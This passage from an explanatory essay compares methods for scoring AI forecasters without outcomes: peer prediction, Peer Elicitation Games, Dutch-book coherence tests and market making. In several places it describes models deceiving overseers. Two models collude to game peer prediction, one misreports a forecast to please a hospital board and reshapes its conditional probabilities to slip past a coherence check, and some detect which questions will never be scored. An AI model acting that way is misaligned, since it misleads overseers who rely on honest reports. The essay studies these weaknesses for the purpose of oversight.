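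Kaplan's third worry is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 凤凰网科技 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two sides' positions overlap. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that the original post already listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs as challenges. Kaplan would keep sharing loss figures but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable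 weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the overall trend for the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Perplexity on one kind of text may not carry over to another, so Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) and their co-authors built a benchmark that measures it separately in 546 domains of English and code. OpenAI's figures come from a single codebase, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in how models split text into tokens make scores hard to compare. For the hospital board, scoring more questions won't make up for a lack of similarity between those questions and the ones that never resolve, because even millions of resolved tokens can rank two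 models in the wrong order for a different task.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Some methods dispense with outcomes and use something else to check the answer. In peer prediction, which economists developed for crowdsourcing, the check is another participant's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does a second, the target. A third model, the expert, gives a probability for the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source receives

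$$\ln \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln \Pr(\text{target's answer}).$$

The source's reward is the difference between the expert's two log scores, so it measures how much the source's answer improved the expert's prediction. The expert receives the sum of the two scores, so it does best by reporting its honest probabilities. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target with every other participant. The target earns nothing, but it doesn't know it is the target, so it still has a reason to answer well.

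Suppose A and C each privately lean towards "yes" half the time on questions like the one about the second site, and they agree on 80% of them. The expert knows this and expects honest answers.

| What A and C do | A's average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | +0.19 |
| A always says "yes", C is honest | −0.22 |
| A says the opposite of what it believes, C is honest | −0.64 |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | +0.19 |
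| Both always say "yes" | +0.47 |

If C is honest, A does best by being honest too, but the last two rows show that the models can do as well or better by deviating together. Qiu and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work that addresses this by assuming that the experts know how everyone behaves and share the participants' prior beliefs. An expert who knew that both models always say "yes" would predict "yes" with certainty in advance, so A would score zero. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This guarantee does not apply to a frozen expert that keeps expecting honest answers. Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an open problem.

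A second theorem replaces the shared prior with the assumption that all priors come from the same population, and that there are enough participants and experts for the differences to average out. Suppose that, for a yes/no question, the information one answer gives about another and the disagreement between priors are each at most 1 nat. By the paper's formula, an overseer would then need about 1,300 participants and as many experts to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 nats by lying. An overseer with two or three models has far fewer, so the case for using the method in practice rests on the experiments.

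For the main training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and no answer key. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge model grade the answers. In a separate evaluation of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models received higher scores.

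The researchers prompted copies of the same model to be either honest or deceptive and checked how well each method's scores told them apart. Judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Surprisingly, peer prediction improved as the gap in ability widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. A possible explanation is that a judge has to assess whether an answer is right, so a stronger model may persuade it, while an expert only has to measure whether one answer makes another more likely. Peer prediction takes more compute, at 20 to 80 GPU hours for two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge grading one of them.

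The finding is encouraging for anyone overseeing models stronger than themselves, but the deceptive models were prompted to deceive, and most of the questions were exam questions, on which honest models tend to agree because they are right. On a question about 2045, honest models may agree because they learned the same mistake. Two models that both read the flu warnings backwards would predict each other perfectly and score very well. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can still do well, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This requires an expert that can make the same inference, which a very small model may struggle to do.

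*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a related idea without any training. One model generates answers, and several others, built on different base models, judge them. The judges earn a score based on the determinant of the table of their joint verdicts. If two judges both accept 40% of the answers, both reject 40%, and disagree on the other 20%, with each accepting half of those, the determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If one judge accepts everything, the determinant is zero. The paper proves that truthful reporting is an equilibrium and that judges who learn over repeated rounds converge to it, and reports better factual accuracy on several benchmarks. Using different base models should reduce shared errors, although the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between model families suggests that many would remain. The determinant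 measures whether the verdicts contain information, and its size stays the same if one judge reverses all its verdicts. The overseer therefore needs some other reason to believe that "accept" means true.

### Betting against a model's own answers

Checking a single model's forecasts against each other can reveal errors before any of the questions resolve. If A gives a 30% chance that the network will need a second site by 2045 and an 80% chance that it won't, at least one of these forecasts is wrong. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book.

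Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measure. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the stake on event $i$, with negative stakes for bets against it. The model's incoherence is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1:

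$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range and 38.33% that it would fall in the next range up, but 81.67% for the two ranges combined. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each of the smaller ranges and sells a third of a unit on the combined range makes a profit of 0.011 whatever the stock does. The overseer can use the same number to repair the forecasts. Raising the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1 makes them consistent and improves their total Brier score under every possible outcome.

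The researchers tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence therefore separated the models much faster, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing clearly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so coherence was a good guide to accuracy for these models.

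That correlation is the best reason to use the test on questions that never resolve, but it has limits. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The correlation also comes from models that differed a lot in coherence, so it may not help distinguish two strong models that are both nearly coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model ten times as incoherent, and adding a relevant news headline also increased incoherence. An overseer who compares two models this way should give them identical prompts and ask related questions in separate sessions, so that a model can't adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

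### Predicting what a person will conclude

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* replaces the missing outcome with a human's final judgement. One model predicts the probability a particular person will give to the answer "yes" after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model supplies arguments and gets more reward the more they move the first model's prediction. This continues until no argument moves the prediction any further. The person then reads the arguments and gives a judgement, which the overseer uses to score the first model.

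Even a question about 2045 always resolves, because the person always reaches a judgement. If the second model finds an argument that persuades people at first but that a good rebuttal would overturn, the first model should ignore that argument, because it is predicting the judgement after the rebuttal. The second model can then gain more by producing the rebuttal.

The method depends on the person ending up closer to the truth after hearing all the arguments. If the best arguments from every side would lead the board to settle on 60%, but an informed forecaster would say 30%, the training rewards the model for saying 60%. Debate between models has the same weakness. It is most serious here, where the overseer compares models by their forecasts because their arguments are too hard to judge.

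All of these methods need an assumption to replace the outcome, and each leaves a different kind of error undetected:

| Method | What replaces the outcome | What the overseer must assume | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Another model's answer | The other models are mostly honest and don't collude | Mistakes the models share |
| Peer Elicitation Games | Verdicts of judges built on different base models | The judges err in different ways | Mistakes the judges share |
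| Dutch-book test | The rules of probability | Coherent models tend to be accurate | Consistent but false forecasts |
| Market making | A person's final judgement | Hearing every argument brings the person closer to the truth | Errors nobody can talk the person out of |

### Mixing scored and unscored questions

Peer prediction gets honest answers from unrewarded targets by not telling them that they are targets. An overseer who can resolve some questions can similarly hide which ones will be scored. Suppose the hospital network wants to know whether the patient was discharged too early in each of 1,000 old cases, but can afford expert review of only 100. It first collects both models' probabilities for all 1,000 cases and then picks the 100 at random.

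A winning record clearly carries over to questions that nobody resolves in only one situation, which is when the cases to be reviewed are chosen by lottery. When 100 of 1,000 cases are drawn at random, no model can tell in advance which will count, so it has no reason to treat the other 900 differently. Because only one case in ten is scored, a model that believes 30% but reports 60% lowers its expected score by just 0.018 nats per case, but the overseer can restore the full 0.18 by multiplying the scores by ten. The reviewed cases should also be similar to the rest, since they are a random sample of the whole. If model A leads by an average of 0.08 nats on the reviewed cases, and the differences vary as they would between constant forecasts of 70% and 50%, its average lead over all 1,000 is probably between about 0.01 and 0.16 nats.

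The scoring works because the network could have resolved any of the 1,000 cases. Nobody can review a question about 2045 this year, and a model can tell that from the date. If it assigns a 1% chance to an answer ever counting, misreporting lowers its expected score by less than 0.002 nats. Increasing all the scores doesn't help, because the model can still distinguish the two kinds of question. Removing the date or disguising the question might help a little, but training would then reward a model for detecting whatever clues remained.

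The overseer can instead tie the distant question to a nearer one. Suppose A gives a 40% chance that admissions will rise by more than 10% by 2028. It also gives a 60% chance that the network will need a second site if they do, and a 10% chance if they don't. These answers imply an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. If A reports 60% to please the board, a Dutch-book test exposes the contradiction, and A can't remove it by changing its 2028 forecast without risking a worse score. But A can raise the two conditional probabilities to 90% and 40%, which gives 60% overall. The forecasts are then consistent, the 2028 forecast is still honest, and no outcome before 2045 will contradict the other forecasts.

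An overseer who has to score models without outcomes can at least test the scoring method first on questions whose outcomes are known. The hospital could run peer prediction or a Dutch-book test on 200 resolved questions without using the outcomes, then check whether the method ranks the models in the same order as their log scores. If the rankings disagree, the hospital has no good reason to trust the method on the second site. If they agree, the method deserves more weight on questions about next year than on questions about 2045, where the models may share mistakes that no resolved question has yet exposed.
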